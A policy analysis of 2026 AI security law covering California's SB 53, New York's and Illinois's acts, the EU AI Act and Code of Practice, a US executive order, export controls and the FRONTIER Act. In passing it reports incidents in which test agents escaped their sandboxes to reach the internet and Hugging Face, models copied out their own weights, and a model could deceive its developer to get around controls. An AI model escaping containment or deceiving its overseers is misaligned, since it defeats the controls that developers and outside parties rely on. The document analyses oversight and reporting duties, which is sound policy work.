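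The evidence on the cost of binding rules is mostly anecdotal. New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017 and on any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, a state legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill modelled partly on those rules, notes that Wall Street didn't move away. This is decent evidence that the rules were bearable for large banks, which, like frontier developers, are wealthy. It doesn't show whether the rules reduced breaches or how much they cost small firms.

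Stewart Gloster and Bruce's main example of rules spurring innovation is "zero trust", a design that treats every request as suspect until the system has verified it. They say it developed through NIST guidance, government purchasing policies and industry standards. That history makes the case for combining voluntary standards with government purchasing requirements at least as strong as the case for legislation.

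## Laws that require security controls

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, made some AI security controls legally binding on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to apply in 2027. All three laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan that covers the protection of model weights, but none lists the controls a company must use.

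### State laws: publish a plan and keep to it

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how they stop outsiders and their own staff from copying or altering unreleased model weights, and how they respond to serious incidents. If a company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

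Companies can ignore a voluntary framework without penalty, but under SB 53 they can be penalized for not following the security plans they publish. They still decide what to promise, because the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer that published a plan to stop only amateur hackers, and stopped them, would comply. The risk of a penalty may also give developers a reason to promise less.

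New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, follow the same pattern. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both also require large developers to keep an ownership statement on file with the state. Only Illinois requires an independent audit.

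| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The attorney general, usually after something has gone wrong | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | $3 million for repeat violations |
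| Illinois's act | January 2027 (first duties) | 72 hours | Independent auditors | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a company was about $66 million better off choosing the security level that was best for itself rather than the level that was best for society, so a $1 million fine wouldn't change its choice. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million.

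SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A company must report the theft of its weights, or a loss of control of a model, only if death or injury results. It would therefore not have to report that a spy had quietly copied its weights. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it as a loss of control. An incident can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. But there must be evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a company could dispute.

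### The EU's cybersecurity duty

The EU's AI Act also covers smaller models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the provider of such a model to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The act doesn't define what is adequate. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while other providers have to show this in their own way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

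The Code requires a developer to state which attackers it aims to stop. These must include outside criminals and insiders, roughly the attackers at RAND's SL3. The Code lists measures such as a register of every device that holds weights, encryption of stored weights, background checks on staff and reviews by outside security experts. A developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as the payment card standard allows. The Code also lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out, which makes it more relevant to the 2026 breaches than SB 53.

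Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed their test-environment breaches.

Such a case would face legal difficulties. The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. That argument seems stronger for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

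The duty to report incidents is also a poor fit. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act reuses a definition of "serious incident" written for finished AI systems, not for the models inside them. An incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The institute thinks only the last of these could plausibly describe the Hugging Face breach. The Code fits better, though it can't bind companies that didn't sign it. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

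### Washington's voluntary framework and the export controls

The US government has no comparable statute. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump instead asked companies to cooperate by submitting unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners (Liu, 2026, *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*). The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models this voluntary framework covers (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained the day it was signed that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House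 AI Executive Order*).

Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it already had enforcement powers. By Mills's account, it sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring an export licence for the Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. The letter also restricted access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide.

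On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Mills calls this the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights. (A January 2025 rule would have covered some weights, but the department dropped it before companies had to comply.)

Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Besides the action against Anthropic, it cites OpenAI's initial limits on the release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested. The argument is persuasive about incentives, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its two best models for more than two weeks has good reason to submit its own model "voluntarily"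 and wait for an answer. "Licensing" is less exact as a legal term here, since the order gives no agency the power to refuse a release, and export controls give the Commerce Department power over transfers to foreigners, not over AI in general.

Companies may be worse off under this arrangement than under a licensing statute, which would normally require published criteria and allow appeals. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which security measures would satisfy the government, or whether it treats competitors alike.

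### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On the day Trump signed the order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a discussion draft of a much broader law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, describes its security provisions. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework that covers the cybersecurity of their model weights. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might soon die or suffer serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

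Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether each framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. The draft would protect these auditors from lawsuits over models they had audited. This protection would encourage firms to become auditors but give them less reason to be careful.

Two smaller provisions address gaps that security practitioners already complain about. One would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust rules, which could help AI companies that want to exchange what they know about distillation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February Congress extended the law only until the end of September. The other would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on whether existing protections for model weights are sufficient.

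For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models. It would not affect their laws on how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act more than most other laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

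In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than any of the three state laws because it would limit companies' freedom to write their own rules. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including how they protect weights, and would have to review them at least once a year.

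The bill classifies developers by revenue and AI spending as well as computing power. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, from which it could redact security details. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A very large developer would also need a licensed organisation to judge at least every six months whether its safeguards were good enough, including for models it uses only internally.

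The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, as shops do with the scanning services that passed vulnerable sites. To try to prevent the same outcome, the bill bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the result of the annual audit. Organisations that assess very large developers could lose their licences if their methods became obsolete, or if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk and they hadn't warned about it. This gives assessors a reason to be strict, provided the Commerce Department is willing to revoke licences.

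### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied to the 2026 breaches

The bill treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. A developer would have to report either within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Each day of delay after that could cost the developer up to $1 million.

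An online analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test sandbox, so a company would have to report the escape as well as fix the hole. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet against the rules around 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Under the analysis's interpretation, OpenAI would have owed the government a report by the end of May. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that agents on a forbidden message board were still under its control. The bill would be stronger if it explicitly counted an escape from a test environment as loss of control.

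A deadline that starts with discovery also doesn't apply to incidents a company hasn't noticed. Anthropic didn't find its first three breaches until July, so its 72 hours would have begun then, at least 12 weeks after the earliest breach. The list of topics that a framework must cover doesn't mention test environments. The new under secretary could add isolation to the minimum requirements, and the audits might uncover an open connection, but Congress would be leaving the regulator to decide whether to require the control most relevant to the breaches.

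### Other bills in Congress

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in September. Several directly concern security.

- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced its introduction on 23 July. OpenAI, which lacked a quick way to halt every run of a test, would have had to build one.
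- **The Secure AI Development Act** would improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. It reached the Senate on 21 July, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).
- **The Stop Rogue AI Act** is meant to let businesses and federal agencies see and stop dangerous agents in their own networks, as Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) explains. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September.
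- **The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act** would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign adversaries, according to Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. It has been introduced in the Senate.
- **The American AI Security Act** would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer announced it on 18 September in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, and the description of its contents comes from Mills.

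The American AI Security Act would make the government's review compulsory, reversing the June order. The review is more a test of what a model can do than a security control, though a developer would have to trust the NSA to keep its model safe during the review.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on an even stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

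Mills wrote on 20 September that neither the Great American AI Act nor the American AI Security Act had reached a floor vote. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) shows that House members were still publishing ideas for new bills two months later. On the day the outline was released, 26 members launched an AI safety caucus. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered it notable that seven of them were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation. Most of the members still came from the party that did not hold the White House.

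### Three ways to join law to standards

SB 53 takes the lightest approach, requiring companies to publish a plan and follow it. Legislators need no technical knowledge, and companies can update their controls whenever they like, but a weak plan is legal. The approach works best if customers, investors and journalists read the plans and punish companies for weak ones, or if a regulator sets a minimum, as the FRONTIER Act would.

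A statute can instead refer to a standard that somebody else maintains. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. Its legislators therefore don't have to amend the law whenever the card industry revises the standard, but they have let a private body decide what the law requires. A legislature could avoid this by naming one fixed version, but the law would then go out of date.

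There are also few security standards for frontier AI that a law could cite yet. NIST has left its control overlays for AI developers and agents until last, and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly covers a company's management process. The EU got around this by commissioning its own Code and letting companies rely on it to show compliance.

The remaining approach rewards companies that meet a standard with some protection from lawsuits. Ohio, Utah and Iowa give a company a defence against some claims over a data breach if its security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Connecticut's law protects only against punitive damages. When a framework changes, Ohio gives companies that use it a year to meet the revised version, so the law's requirements stay current without demanding immediate changes.

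Businesses like this kind of legal protection because it is voluntary. But it is useful only to a company that expects to be sued, and courts examine the company's controls only after a breach. It also takes away a claim that some victims would otherwise have had, which may be justified if the standard prevents many breaches, but not if companies can meet it through paperwork alone. A standard for AI developers would have to cover harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, while existing frameworks mostly concern an organisation's own systems.

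### Should voluntary rules lead to binding ones?

Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, argues that regulation should start with voluntary rules, known as soft law. Soft law is quick to write and easy to correct, and it helps regulators learn about the technology. But nobody can enforce it, so Liu wants legislators to test ideas as soft law and then turn the successful ones into hard law, which courts can enforce.

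The main example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which President Obama ordered in 2013 and NIST published in 2014. Congress passed a law in 2014 that kept it voluntary. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, so agencies were already using its vocabulary when President Trump required them to adopt it in 2017. He gave them 90 days to report their progress, and an agency that did badly risked losing part of its IT budget. Government contractors then adopted the framework too, much of the private sector made it the default, and some states wrote it into their liability laws.

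Liu contrasts this with Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012 that the administration openly intended to make law. Industry attacked the 2015 draft as a barrier to innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress would sponsor it. Liu thinks the outcomes differed because the government could use budgets and contracts to spread the cybersecurity framework, but had no such leverage over companies like Facebook. Because the government buys a lot of AI, Liu thinks it could use budgets and contracts this way again.

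The history supports a more modest conclusion than Liu draws. The framework became compulsory for federal agencies, but as Liu acknowledges, it is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. It is therefore a good argument for using government purchasing, but a weaker one for expecting soft law to become statutes that bind AI developers. The privacy code looks like the closer precedent for the Great American AI Act, which has also been criticized by both industry and civil society and would also override state laws. The executive order forbids licensing, so it was presumably not meant as a first step towards licensing.

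Other writers think soft law should remain the normal way of governing technology. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) argued that Congress can't keep pace with technical change and that the agencies it delegates to are overwhelmed too. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) made a similar case for AI, while noting that many industries use both hard and soft law. These arguments predate the current models, but legislators still hear them. In *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*, Seewald (2026) reported that New Jersey bills drew warnings in October 2026 about cost, fast-changing models and a patchwork of state rules.

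Cost is the weakest of these objections to the security laws, because their main duties apply only to very large companies. A start-up or a university would have to spend $1 billion on AI in three years before the FRONTIER Act required an audit. The patchwork of state laws is also less of a problem than it sounds, because all three require much the same framework. A company can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

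Rigidity is a more serious problem. The FRONTIER Act leaves technical detail to regulations that the Commerce Department must review every year, which answers much of Thierer's complaint if the department has enough staff for the reviews. But the department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

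Colorado shows the danger of legislating too early. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and repealed it in May 2026 before its main duties took effect. According to Mills, the replacement focuses on automated decisions about people and drops the requirement for a risk management programme. Companies that had prepared early had paid for a programme the state no longer required.

That risk varies a good deal between controls. Multifactor authentication, a register of where weights are stored and default-deny networks around dangerous tests are old ideas that a legislature could require now with little risk of regretting it. Nobody yet knows how to certify that a model has no backdoor or how to keep out the most capable government hackers, and a law that required either would probably end up like Colorado's.
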